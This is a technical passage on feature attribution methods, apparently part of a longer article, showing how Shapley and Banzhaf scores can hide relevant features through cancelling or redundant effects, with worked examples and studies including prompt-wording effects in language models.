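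Their baseline is the average over all eight possible inputs, each equally likely, which has an output of 1/2. Knowing x₁ alone leaves this average unchanged, while knowing x₂ = 1 or x₃ = 1 raises it to 3/4. Working out the other coalitions gives dividends of 1/4 each for features 2 and 3, +1/4 for the pair {1, 2} and −1/4 for the pair {1, 3}. All others are zero. The Shapley scores are therefore

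Feature 1: 1/8 − 1/8 = 0

Feature 2: 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375

Feature 3: 1/4 − 1/8 = 0.125.

These are the scores of Huang and Marques-Silva's smallest example, which is the same model with its inputs renumbered. Averaging the baseline makes the two pair dividends smaller, but they still cancel, so feature 1 scores zero under every semivalue.

The exact zero depends on features 2 and 3 having the same distribution in the data. If the background features are independent and equal 1 with probabilities r, a and b, the curve for feature 1 is (1 − r)(a − b)(1 − p), which is zero everywhere when a = b. If x₁ is 1 in half of the rows, x₂ in 60% and x₃ in 50%, feature 1's Shapley and Banzhaf scores are both 0.025, and no semivalue gives it more than 0.05. Its marginal effect is still +0.25 when it is added to feature 2 alone and −0.20 when it is added to feature 3 alone. A small imbalance in the data therefore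 makes the score nonzero but leaves it nearly as misleading.

A relevant feature is never null in these averaged games. Removing it from a minimal set breaks the guarantee, so some of the remaining possible inputs give a different output and the average changes. So whenever a relevant feature scores zero, its effects must have cancelled. Huang and Marques-Silva's brute-force search is therefore informative about cancellation as well as logic. They went through all 65,536 functions of four binary features and computed the exact Shapley scores at each of the 16 possible inputs.

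| Finding at one or more inputs | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant feature scores zero | 7,800 | 11.9% |
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 65,320 | 99.7% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score, ignoring sign, than a relevant one | 40,448 | 61.7% |
| A relevant feature scores zero while an irrelevant one does not | 2,592 | 4.0% |

Of the 4.2 million scores in the search, 43,008 (about 1%) were zero scores for a relevant feature. More than 7,800 functions may have cancelling features, because a feature can be irrelevant under the paper's definition without being null.

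These percentages describe functions whose outputs are all chosen arbitrarily, and training is unlikely to produce such functions equally often. Huang and Marques-Silva also examined six classifiers built from decision trees they had trained on public datasets, with six to ten features each. No relevant feature scored exactly zero in any of them, but irrelevant features outscored relevant ones on 3% to 59% of inputs, depending on the dataset.

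### The general construction

Huang and Marques-Silva extend the selector to every odd number of features. They take any non-constant function of m inputs, add a copy that reads m different inputs, and add one more feature that selects between the two. When the input being explained gives both functions the same values and both output 1, the selecting feature is relevant but has a Shapley score of 0. For even numbers of features from four upwards, a variant with two extra features gives a relevant feature a score of 0 and an irrelevant feature a nonzero score in the same model.

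Their theorem concerns Shapley scores, but the selecting feature scores zero under every semivalue. If we replace each member of any coalition of the other features with its counterpart in the other function, we get a coalition of the same size. This swaps the two functions, so the selecting feature's marginal effect on the new coalition has the same magnitude and the opposite sign. The effects therefore average to zero within each coalition size, which is the condition derived above. The argument works however complicated the functions are, because it requires only that one be a copy of the other.

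### Beyond Boolean models

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) extended the criticism to features with more than two values and classifiers with more than two classes. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) collects later examples, including models with numerical outputs. In one, the output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, the output is 3/2 if x₂ is 1 and −1/2 if x₂ is 0. At (1, 1), the value of feature 1 alone guarantees the output, so feature 2 is irrelevant. But when absent features are averaged uniformly over their values, feature 1 has marginal effects of +1/4 and −1/4 and scores 0, while feature 2 scores 1/4.

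This case is closer to exclusive-or than to the selector it resembles. The order totals of feature 1 are 1/4 and −1/2, so its curve is (1 − 2p)/4, and a semivalue with p = 1/4 gives it a score of 1/8. Another example, built to answer the objection that real models are often continuous, is also closer to exclusive-or. Its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the inputs, and the curve of feature 1 is 1/2 − p.

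Another of their examples is a classifier with three features and classes labelled 0, 1, 4 and 7. Feature 1 guarantees the prediction, but its Shapley score is 0 because its curve, −5/12 + 2p/3 + p²/4, happens to average zero over p from 0 to 1. Its Banzhaf score, the curve's value at p = 1/2, is −1/48. The Shapley score also depends on treating the class labels as numbers, so renaming class 7 as class 8 would change it to −1/18. The example is valid, but its zero is much more fragile than the selector's.

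### Whether Shapley scores should track relevance

Huang and Marques-Silva conclude from such cases that Shapley scores are inadequate for explaining predictions. One reply is that the scores were never meant to track logical relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva mention a version of this reply as a possible criticism of earlier work on flawed explanations, namely that some tools aim to rank features by importance, not to select the ones relevant to the prediction. Létoffé and colleagues quote SHAP users who acknowledge the reported limitations but point to SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness" and to more than 34,000 citations of the paper that introduced it. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity can't establish rigour.

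The reply about relevance is convincing where an irrelevant feature has a nonzero score, which is by far the most common mismatch in the search. For the selector at (1, 0, 1), the values x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 guarantee an output of 0, so feature 3 is irrelevant. Its Shapley score of 1/8 is not a mistake, because learning that x₃ = 1 before anything else raises the average output from 1/2 to 3/4. The score measures how the average output changes as we learn the features, whereas relevance concerns which values are enough to fix the output, so there is no reason to expect the two to agree.

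It is much less convincing where a relevant feature scores zero. For the selector at (1, 1, 1), if we already know x₂ = 1, learning that x₁ = 1 raises the average output from 3/4 to 1. If we know x₃ = 1 instead, learning that x₁ = 1 lowers the average from 3/4 to 1/2. Both changes are among the marginal effects that the Shapley score summarizes, so even without the logical definition we can see that the zero hides x₁'s effects.

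The critics Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, now attribute the failures to the game that SHAP uses rather than to the Shapley rule. Il Idrissi and colleagues similarly argue that a sharing rule can't repair a badly chosen game. One replacement game that Létoffé and colleagues propose gives a coalition the value 1 if its features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. Adding a feature can't remove that guarantee, so no marginal effect is negative and the effects can't cancel in the average. A feature's Shapley score in this game is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

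For the selector at (1, 1, 1), the coalitions {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3} have the value 1. The dividends are 1 for each of the two pairs and −1 for all three features together, so feature 1 scores 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, feature 2 scores 2/3 and feature 3 scores 1/6. Feature 1 now has a nonzero score, but the score doesn't show that it raises the output alongside feature 2 and lowers it alongside feature 3. The game also gives the value 0 to any coalition that doesn't guarantee the output, even one that moves the average output from 0.5 to 0.99.

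The corrected scores can rank features very differently from SHAP. Létoffé and colleagues compared the two rankings on eleven datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top features. The mean overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers and 0 on images of handwritten digits. They describe the results as showing essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the small datasets. For complex models, they check the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so it could still fail on an input outside the sample.

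## Redundant features, whose scores shrink without reaching zero

The selecting feature scores zero because it raises the output in some coalitions and lowers it in others. Redundant features also have dividends of both signs, but they never lower the output. Their scores can therefore become very small but cannot be exactly zero.

### Ten copies of one signal

Suppose a building's alarm sounds if at least one of its ten detectors senses smoke. This model is the "or" of ten inputs. At an input of all ones, with a baseline of zeros, every coalition has the value 1 except the empty one, which has the value 0. If the empty coalition also had the value 1, the terms of the dividend formula would cancel completely for every non-empty S. The only thing left is the missing term for the empty coalition, with its sign reversed:

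m(S) = (−1)^(|S|+1).

Single copies therefore have a dividend of +1, pairs −1, triples +1, and so on.

A copy raises the output by 1 if no other copy is present, and otherwise has no effect. If there are n copies and each of the others is present with probability p, the copy's mean marginal effect is the probability that all the others are absent:

g(p) = (1 − p)^(n−1).

Its value at p = 1/2 gives a Banzhaf score of 1/2^(n−1), and its average over p gives a Shapley score of 1/n.

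| Copies | Shapley score of each | Banzhaf score of each | Sum of the Banzhaf scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 5/16 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/512 | 5/256 |

When a feature has ten copies, each copy has a Shapley score of 0.1 and a Banzhaf score of about 0.002. Any one copy produces the whole effect of 1 on its own, but removing one copy from the full input changes nothing.

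The dividends that make up each copy's score of 0.1 nearly cancel. For each copy, the dividends at orders 1 through 10 total 1, −9, 36, −84, 126, −126, 84, −36, 9 and −1. The Shapley rule divides each total by its order, after which the positive ones add up to 51.2 and the negative ones to −51.1.

Using an averaged baseline scales all the scores by the same factor, as long as the ten inputs are also copies of each other in the background data. Every background row then has all ten on or all ten off. If they are on in 30% of the rows, the baseline output is 0.3, each non-empty coalition has the value 0.7, and all the scores are 70% of those in the table.

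### Opposite-sign dividends without opposite-sign effects

Each of a feature's marginal effects is a sum of some of its dividends, so a feature that raises the output in one coalition and lowers it in another must have dividends of both signs. But a feature can have dividends of both signs without ever lowering the output. Each of the ten copies belongs to 256 coalitions with a dividend of +1 and 256 with a dividend of −1, yet its marginal effects are all 0 or 1. In exclusive-or, the pair's dividend of −2 turns a feature's effect of +1 into −1, while in the "or" of two copies, the pair's dividend of −1 only reduces the effect to 0.

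This difference decides whether a score can reach zero. As in ordinary voting games, a score of zero proves that a feature is null if its marginal effects are never negative or never positive. Suppose that feature i's effects are never negative and that it adds some amount M > 0 to a coalition S. No other term in the average can offset this contribution, so

score(i) ≥ M · (weight of S).

The right-hand side is positive under the Shapley and Banzhaf rules because both give every coalition a positive weight. Redundancy alone can therefore shrink a feature's score but not reduce it to zero.

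The positive weights are essential. The left-out effect, which ignores all but the largest coalition, is 0 for every one of the ten copies.

The condition applies to one feature at a time, so other features may still have effects of both signs. *The Impact of Negation on the Complexity of the Shapley Value* (Reshef, Kimelfeld and Livshits, 2019) applies it to database queries, where the players are rows of the database and the value depends on whether the query's answer is true. One of its queries asks whether any farmer exports a product to a country where it doesn't grow. A row that lists a farmer can only help to make the answer true, and a row that lists where a product grows can only help to make it false, so a score of zero for either row proves that it never affects the answer. The paper shows that a row that does affect the answer can score zero only if it has both positive and negative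 effects, and gives a two-row version of exclusive-or as an example. *Responsibility Measures for Conjunctive Queries with Negation* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a row that can make the query true scores zero under Shapley, Banzhaf and similar rules, while a row that can only make it false has a nonzero score.

If a model outputs only 0 or 1 and a feature's effects are never negative, each effect is 0 or 1, and the feature's Banzhaf score, their plain average, is the proportion of coalitions in which adding it changes the output. *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) states the equivalent result for monotone functions, whose output never falls when an input rises. Each copy's Banzhaf score of 1/512 is therefore accurate, because adding the copy changes the output for only one of the 512 coalitions of the other nine. With ten features, 1/512 is also the lowest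 Banzhaf score possible for a feature that raises the output for at least one coalition and never lowers it.

Shapley scores can shrink far below 1/n. Reshef and colleagues construct a database in which 2n + 1 rows are players and the remaining rows are always present. One player makes the query true only if n particular players are present and the other n are absent. Its Shapley score is n!·n!/(2n + 1)!. With 21 players, that is about 1 in 3.9 million, which rounds to 0.00 at two decimal places.

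The guarantee also applies only to exact scores, but software often estimates scores from a sample of coalitions. If we estimate the Banzhaf score of one of the ten copies from 1,000 random coalitions of the other nine, there is a 14% chance that none of the coalitions is empty, which makes the estimate exactly zero.

### From additive features to exclusive-or

Redundancy and the cancellation in exclusive-or both occur in one family of two-feature games. Let v({1}) = v({2}) = 1 and v({1,2}) = c. The joint dividend is c − 2, so each feature's Shapley and Banzhaf scores both equal 1 + (c − 2)/2 = c/2.

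| c | Kind of pair | Joint dividend | Alone effect | Left-out effect | Score of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Additive | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | Partial overlap | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | Duplicates | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Conflict | −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | Exclusive-or | −2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The joint dividend is negative whenever c is below 2, but the left-out effect, c − 1, is negative only when c is below 1. When c is between 1 and 2, the features overlap, but each still helps or does no harm. When c is below 1, they conflict, and the score is an average of a positive and a negative effect.

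The score falls steadily through the whole range, with no change at c = 1, where the left-out effect becomes negative. A Shapley score of 0.25 could belong to one of two conflicting features or to one of four harmless copies. The joint dividend is negative in both cases, so its sign can't distinguish them either, and we have to look at the marginal effects.

### Shares of credit and sizes of effects

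Ten shares of 0.1 are a reasonable way to divide the credit. The output changed by 1, so the shares should sum to 1, and nothing distinguishes one copy from another. Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021), in *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, defend this way of dividing credit for investment strategies whose parts can be switched on and off. If two duplicate parts produce a gain of 1, switching on either part alone produces the full gain, so their separate effects sum to 2. Removing either part while the other stays on changes nothing, so those effects sum to 0. If we add the parts in a fixed order, the first receives 1 and the second 0, although they are identical. The Shapley rule gives each part 1/2. That split is sensible for setting bonus payments, one of the uses Moehle, Boyd and Ang suggest.

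Moehle and colleagues also think that two parts should share the credit equally if neither does anything without the other. That is fair too, but equal shares can then describe opposite situations. The table compares three models, each with ten inputs, all equal to 1, and a baseline of zeros.

| Model | Alone effect | Left-out effect | Shapley score | Banzhaf score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Or": any one input is enough | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
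| Average of the inputs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "And": all ten are necessary | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

The Shapley scores are the same in all three models, and the Banzhaf scores are the same for "or" and "and". The Banzhaf scores match because "and" is the dual of "or". Il Idrissi and colleagues define the dual of a game as the game in which a group's value is the output lost when the whole group is removed from the full input. Taking the dual replaces p with 1 − p in a feature's curve, so (1 − p)^9 becomes p^9. This doesn't change the curve's midpoint or average, so a game and its dual always have the same Banzhaf and Shapley scores.

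In the "or" model, each copy can contribute 1 on its own, and removing one while the others remain changes the output by 0, so the Shapley score of 0.1 matches neither value. This matters when we rank features. If we add an eleventh input that always contributes 0.15, it scores 0.15 under both rules and ranks first, ahead of ten inputs that can each contribute 1. Its Banzhaf score is about 77 times that of each copy. Seven copies are enough to put the small feature first under the Shapley rule, and four are enough under the Banzhaf rule.

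The ranking correctly puts the eleventh input first if we may remove only one input, because no other single removal changes the output. But it is wrong as a ranking of which input can produce the largest change. A score based on the largest marginal effect would put the copies first.

For someone who wants to discard unnecessary features, redundant features score too high rather than too low. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (Lei You, 2026) treats whole AI models as the players and shows that a model can have a positive Shapley score even if a mixture of the other models reproduces its behaviour exactly. The paper concludes that Shapley scores are suitable for sharing rewards but not for finding what can be removed.

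In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) make the same point about features that predict an outcome. In their example, feature 2 is feature 1 plus noise, feature 3 is feature 2 plus more noise, and the outcome is feature 3 plus noise. The value of a coalition is how much it improves the prediction. The three features are worth 1, 2 and 3 alone, and a coalition is worth as much as its best member. The Shapley scores are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, although features 1 and 2 add nothing once feature 3 is known.

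Their remedy is to report each feature's smallest marginal effect instead of the average, which gives 0, 0 and 1. This works well in the chain, where one feature makes the others unnecessary. But with ten exact copies, each copy's smallest effect is 0, and an analyst who discarded them all would lose the entire signal. Zheng and Raskutti assume conditions that make the smallest sufficient set of features unique, and exact copies violate those conditions.

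### How a copy changes the other scores

Adding a copy can also change the scores of features that it doesn't duplicate. Suppose that features A and B raise the output by 1 together and do nothing separately, so each scores 1/2. Now add C, a copy of B, so that A raises the output by 1 with either B or C. A's Shapley score rises to 2/3, while B and C score 1/6 each. A now appears four times as important as B, although the copy added no information. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) raises this objection for scores that average over absent features given the present ones. Two models can behave identically on all realistic data and still give different relative scores because one has an extra column. The paper also describes a proposal to abandon symmetry so that fully redundant features score zero and leave the other scores unchanged.

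The new scores depend on how often one copy arrives before the other. Without the copy, each feature's Shapley score is half its alone effect plus half its left-out effect. When we duplicate feature 1, its score becomes one third of its original alone effect plus one sixth of its original left-out effect. Feature 2's score becomes one third of its alone effect plus two thirds of its left-out effect, because feature 1 or its copy is now more likely to arrive before it. *What makes you unique?* (2021) derives these formulas for a game that measures how much each variable helps to single out a person in a dataset, and gives an email address and a mobile phone number as an example of near-duplicates. In this game, a duplicate lowers the original variable's score, but not to zero.

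Duplicating a feature can raise or lower its total score. In the example with A, B and C, the total falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, study games with diminishing returns, where a player's marginal effect never grows as the coalition grows. They prove that duplicating a player never lowers its total Shapley score in these games and often raises it. In one of their examples, a player adds on average 3 to the empty coalition, 2 to a coalition of one and 1 to a coalition of two. Its Shapley score is 2, but two copies score 7/3 together. They worry that a seller in a data market could earn more by offering the same dataset under two names.

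The Banzhaf rule removes this incentive, but it can shrink the total score of a duplicated feature. The total Banzhaf score of r copies is r/2^(r−1) times the original score. The first extra copy leaves the total unchanged and each further one reduces it, so a seller gains nothing by duplicating data. However, a signal that a model receives through ten identical inputs keeps only about 2% of its score.

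Correlated data can have a similar effect even if the model ignores one of the features. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the model X₁ + X₂ with an unused third feature whose correlation with X₁ is ρ. If the scores divide the output's variance according to how much of it each group of features explains, X₃ receives ρ²/4, which comes out of X₁'s share of 1/2. With a correlation of 0.9, X₁ scores about 0.30 and the unused feature about 0.20. They also describe a rule that shares the dual game in proportion to the features' effects, which gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Against a fixed baseline, X₃ would be null and score zero.

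### Removing every copy together

We can remove nine of the ten copies without changing the output, but removing the last one lowers it by 1. Removing a group of copies takes away every dividend that involves at least one of them, so the output falls by the sum of those dividends. For a single copy, there are 256 dividends of +1 and 256 of −1, which sum to 0. For nine copies, there are 511 of each sign, which also sum to 0, and the remaining copy's own dividend of +1 maintains the output. For all ten copies, there are 512 of +1 and 511 of −1, so the output falls by 1.

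*Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) also scores whole groups, using the Banzhaf influence index. This index averages the effect of adding the whole group at once over all coalitions of the features outside it. For a single copy, it equals the Banzhaf score of 1/512, and it doubles with each copy we add to the group, reaching 1/2 for nine copies and 1 for all ten. If we had treated the ten copies as one feature from the start, that feature would have scored 1 under both rules and ranked far above the feature worth 0.15.

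In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) show that removing one agent at a time can be a very poor measure of contribution when language models work as a team. If three agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points, each has a Shapley score of 14/3 and a left-out effect of 0. When they cloned every agent in a three-agent system that answers medical questions, the left-out effects had a rank correlation of 0 with the Shapley scores, because each agent's clone could always replace it.

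*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared single and group removal directly. Four AI models answered questions about long documents in which the necessary fact appeared more than once, for example in a chart and in the text. For each correct answer, the researchers covered either the location that a benchmark lists as the source or every known location of the fact. Between 76% and 94% of the answers stayed correct when only the listed source was covered, but only 20% to 53% did when every known copy was covered. Between 41% and 56% of the answers were unaffected by removing the listed source but became wrong when every copy was removed. Covering random text of the same total area changed at most about 10% of answers. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model. Yuan and colleagues also chose the questions so that a copy was always available, so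 the results show how much single removal can miss when copies exist, but not how often it does so in general.

They also observed this dilution in ContextCite, an existing method that scores passages by fitting a linear model to many runs in which each passage is kept with probability 1/2. The fit would estimate Banzhaf scores if it did not penalize nonzero coefficients. When a fact had copies, the passage listed as its source received about a third of the score of a comparable passage without copies, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together received about as much as one uncopied passage. The rankings of individual passages varied considerably with the number of runs, so the averages are more reliable than any single score.

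To remove features as a group, we have to know which ones belong together. Yuan and colleagues tried to find the copies automatically by asking a model whether other passages stated the same fact. Covering the passages it found achieved 78% of the extra effect of covering every copy they had annotated. A simpler rule, which covered every passage containing the same number or phrase, had at least as large an effect but covered three times the area, including much unrelated text. Even with a perfect list of copies, we still wouldn't know which one the model had read, because the answer would stay the same if any one of them were removed.

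## Cancellation measured in trained models

Most of the examples so far are models designed to have cancelling effects. To see whether training produces the same pattern, we need a trained model's output for many coalitions. Mohammadi collected such outputs from language models while studying whether these models can stand in for customers in market research.

### Wording changes as features

Mohammadi wanted to know how much a simulated customer's choice depends on the products and how much on the way the question is written. In the main example, the model must say which of two flights it prefers by answering "A" or "B". Flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, while Flight B costs $350 and takes two. The measured output is the log-odds of "A", which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "A" to the probability of "B". It is 0 when the answers are equally likely and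 positive when "A" is more likely.

The study covers four models with downloadable weights: Meta's Muse Glimmer, Google's Gemma 4 12B and Gemma 4 31B, and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model answered 48 questions, split equally among flights, hotels and smartphones.

Mohammadi attributed the models' answers to features in two ways. In one, the edit game, the features are small edits to the question that don't alter the choice itself, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option" or a comma with a semicolon. The baseline is the original wording. The flight question has ten such edits, which give 1,024 possible wordings. Mohammadi ran the models on all of them, so the Shapley scores are exact.

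In the word game, the features are the 49 pieces of the flight question, mostly single words, prices, travel times and line breaks. An underscore replaces each absent word. Running all 2^49 coalitions was impossible, so Mohammadi drew 1,000 random orderings of the pieces and averaged what each piece added when it joined. The resulting Shapley scores are estimates with known standard errors.

### The word "only" before a price

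The clearest case of cancellation comes from writing "costs only $200" instead of "costs $200", which is meant to make the price look small. Making this change to the original wording raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, an increase of 0.38 in log-odds, and changed its more likely answer from B to A.

Mohammadi then added "only" to each of the 1,024 wordings. The word raised the probability of the cheaper flight in 347 of them, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. If we treat "only" as an eleventh feature alongside the ten edits, these changes are its marginal effects. Its Shapley score is 0.03. Mohammadi also reports the unweighted mean of the effects, −0.01, which is the Banzhaf score.

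The alone effect, which is the effect at the original wording, has a weight of 1/11 in the Shapley score and contributes 0.375/11 = 0.034. This is roughly the whole score, so the other 1,023 effects cancel almost completely. Judging by the scores only, a reader would conclude that the word makes no difference, but would conclude that it works as intended after testing it at the original wording, or that it backfires after testing it at any of 429 other wordings.

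Some of the smallest sign changes may be due to rounding, because Muse Glimmer's log-odds mostly change in steps of 1/16. The effect at the original wording is six steps.

Other effects in the same question keep their sign. Raising Flight A's price by $150 lowered Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 3.25 with the original wording and by 2.50 after all ten edits. In the two Gemma models, "only" lowered the probability of the cheaper flight in 1,021 and 994 of the 1,024 wordings, with Shapley scores of −2.96 and −2.74. These scores describe the word's effect well, although it was the opposite of the intended one.

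### Edits and words whose effects change sign

The edits can also cancel, and so can the words of the question. The table gives some of Muse Glimmer's results for the same pair of flights, in log-odds of "A".

| Feature | Game | Alone effect | Left-out effect | Shapley score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the two option lines | Edit | +0.38 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| A space after the question mark | Edit | +0.25 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
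| "$350" | Word | −0.25 | +1.50 | −0.03 |
| "5 hours" | Word | +0.25 | −1.94 | −0.20 |
| "B." at the end of the instruction | Word | −4.94 | −2.00 | −1.30 |

Putting both options on one line raised the log-odds when it was the only edit and lowered them by the same amount when it was the last of ten. The extra space must also have effects of both signs, although the table shows only a positive effect and a zero. Its effect as the only edit adds 0.25/10 = 0.025 to its score, so the score can be negative only if the space lowers the log-odds in some other wording.

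The price "$350" has the most misleading score. Removing it from the complete question lowers the log-odds by 1.50, which cuts the probability of choosing Flight A from 0.438 to about 0.15. This makes sense because Flight A looks like less of a bargain when the other price is missing. Yet its score is slightly negative, and with a standard error of 0.02 we can't distinguish it from zero.

Cancellation is only part of why the scores of prices and travel times are small. Mohammadi points out that the average includes many questions with most words missing, where a lone price means little. For "5 hours", the score has the same sign as the left-out effect but is about a tenth of its size, and much of that difference probably comes from weak effects rather than opposing ones.

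Still, the alone and left-out effects have opposite signs for about half of the 49 pieces Mohammadi lists for this question.

For all four models and all three products, Mohammadi checked how often an edit's Shapley score had the same sign as its alone effect. The Shapley score is an average of the edit's effects, including the alone effect, so an edit whose two signs differ must have both positive and negative effects. For Muse Glimmer and the two Gemma models, the signs agreed for 70% to 87.5% of edits in the median question, depending on the model and product. At least 12.5% to 30% of edits therefore had effects of both signs. The true proportion could be higher, because an edit's effects can change sign even when its Shapley score and alone effect agree. Qwen's signs almost always agreed, but Mohammadi counted most of its edit effects as zero because repeated measurements of its log-odds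 can differ by up to 0.31.

Small scores also affect Mohammadi's headline result, the "attribute share", which is the fraction of the Shapley scores' total magnitude that belongs to the two prices and two travel times. For Muse Glimmer and this pair of flights, the share is only 11.2%, even though removing any one of these four values from the complete question shifts the log-odds by 1.50 to 2.31. The magnitudes are taken after each piece's effects have been averaged, so effects that cancelled within a score don't count towards the share. A low share therefore doesn't mean that the model ignores the products. All four models chose the better flight, with a probability above 0.9, in each of the ten questions where one flight was better on one attribute and no worse on the other.

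### What the effects imply about the dividends

Mohammadi reports marginal effects and Shapley scores but not dividends, because the aim was to divide up credit for the answer. Some features have both positive and negative marginal effects, so there must also be both positive and negative dividends.

The edit that joins the option lines has an alone effect of +0.375 before rounding, which is its own dividend, and a left-out effect of −0.375, which is the sum of all its dividends. Its joint dividends therefore sum to −0.75. The Shapley rule gives each member at most half of a joint dividend, so if all the joint dividends were negative, they could lower the score by at most 0.375, to 0. The actual score is −0.08, so some joint dividends must be positive, though the negative ones outweigh them.

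This reasoning doesn't show whether the joint dividends of "$350" cancel. Its own dividend is −0.25, and its joint dividends sum to +1.75 but add only about 0.22 to the score, roughly an eighth of their sum. The joint dividends could all be positive and belong mostly to groups of about eight pieces, or some could be negative and partly cancel the positive ones.

In the edit game, the outputs for all 1,024 wordings are enough to calculate every dividend, but the dividends of the largest groups would be unreliable. The dividend of all ten edits adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, each rounded to the nearest 1/16. If the rounding errors are independent, they typically add up to about 0.6, which is more than the Shapley score of any edit. In the word game, 1,000 orders cover at most about 50,000 coalitions, far too few to calculate the dividends of large groups.

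### Dividend signs in other networks

In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (2023), Ren, Gao and colleagues calculated dividends directly in trained networks that classify images, three-dimensional shapes and rows of tabular data. Relatively few dividends were large, and most were close to zero. *HarsanyiNet* (2023), which introduces a network designed to calculate Shapley scores in a single pass, reports the same pattern. In a further test on three language models, Ren and colleagues found that high-order dividends were usually close to zero. All of these results concern the sizes of dividends.

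Evidence on the signs of dividends comes from PointNet++, a network that recognizes objects from points on their surfaces. Each part of a motorbike counted as one feature. The dividend for the light and the front wheel was usually positive, and the dividend for the front wheel, back frame and middle frame was usually negative. The front wheel therefore belongs to two groups whose dividends usually change its score in opposite directions.

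Whether the front wheel's score is near zero depends on the sizes of these dividends. Suppose it has only these two, with values a and −b. Its Shapley score is then a/2 − b/3, which is zero when b is 1.5 times a, and its Banzhaf score is a/2 − b/4, which is zero when b is twice a. Any two dividends of opposite sign cancel at least partly, but with so few large dividends, an exact zero would need a coincidence, whereas two matching branches guarantee it in the selector.

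To prove that large dividends are rare, Ren and colleagues assume, among other things, that the network's average output rises as more of the input becomes visible, and their measurements support this. This assumption still allows cancellation, because the average can rise even if individual features have negative effects. In the selector at (1, 1, 1), the average coalition value rises from 0 to 1/3, 2/3 and 1 as features are added, yet the selecting feature has effects of +1 and −1 and a score of zero.

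*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses changes in interactions to measure how sensitive 50 open language models are to the wording of their instructions. It identifies unstable interactions as a possible source of this sensitivity. That fits Mohammadi's results, in which the effect of one edit depends on which other edits are present.

### Which kind of irrelevance a zero score identifies

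Raskutti and colleagues approach the problem from statistics, where a null hypothesis defines exactly what "no effect" means. They argue that "irrelevant" can mean several things. A feature may be unrelated to the outcome in the data, add no information once the other features are known, leave prediction error unchanged when removed, have no influence on a model's output, or have no causal effect. For each method, they ask which kind of irrelevance it is meant to detect and whether a result of zero establishes it.

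What a Shapley score is meant to measure depends on how the game defines a coalition's value. If absent features take fixed baseline values, the score is about the model's dependence on the feature. If the value is the average output when we set the coalition's features by intervention, the score is about the feature's causal effect on the output. If the value is a reduction in prediction error, the score is about the feature's usefulness for prediction.

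Raskutti and colleagues prove that a feature scores zero in the causal game if setting its value doesn't change the average output in any coalition. The condition must cover every coalition. In exclusive-or with balanced data, for example, setting feature 1 alone leaves the average output at 1/2, but the feature scores −1/4 at (1, 1). A feature can also score zero when the condition fails, because effects of opposite sign can cancel, as in the earlier examples.

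In the prediction game, the target is a different kind of irrelevance, where removing the feature from the full set leaves the error unchanged. Such a feature can still have a positive score, as in the chain of noisy features in the previous section.

They also found that cancellation affects methods other than Shapley scores. In Integrated Gradients, positive and negative slopes along the path can cancel. A partial dependence plot, which shows the average output as one feature varies, can be flat for the same reason. If the model is x₁x₂ and x₂ averages zero, the plot for x₁ is flat even though the output depends on x₁ whenever x₂ is not zero.

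Raskutti and colleagues tested eleven importance measures on simulated data with known answers. In two of their ten simulations, the outcome depends only on interactions. One uses the products of three pairs of features, and the other uses an exclusive-or within each pair. Twelve further features are noise. MinSHAP, which reports each feature's smallest marginal effect, scored every feature zero in both simulations, because each important feature is useless for prediction without its partner.

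These simulations don't show how often terms cancel in Shapley scores, because they use the prediction game. In that game, extra information can't increase the error of an optimal predictor, so the marginal effects are all zero or positive and can't cancel. In the exclusive-or simulation, one member of a pair alone doesn't reduce the error, but both together reduce it by some amount G, so each scores G/2. The same exclusive-or relationship can therefore produce zero scores when we explain a model's output and positive scores when we explain its accuracy.

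Their measure of success, the share of total importance that a method gives to irrelevant features, would also miss partial cancellation. A method that gives the noise features exactly zero counts as successful even if an important feature's score has almost vanished. This probably explains why partial dependence did well on the products of pairs, where its plots should be flat with unlimited data. In a finite sample, the average of the other feature in the pair differs slightly from zero, which is enough to separate the important features from the noise.

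### How often effects cancel

Raskutti and colleagues present cancellation as a limit on what can be concluded from a zero score, "rather than a claim that cancellation is common in applications". They add that, to their knowledge, the work that introduced causal Shapley scores neither shows that cancellation is frequent nor gives a general condition that rules it out. Their remark is about causal Shapley scores, but the other evidence here doesn't establish how often cancellation occurs in general either.

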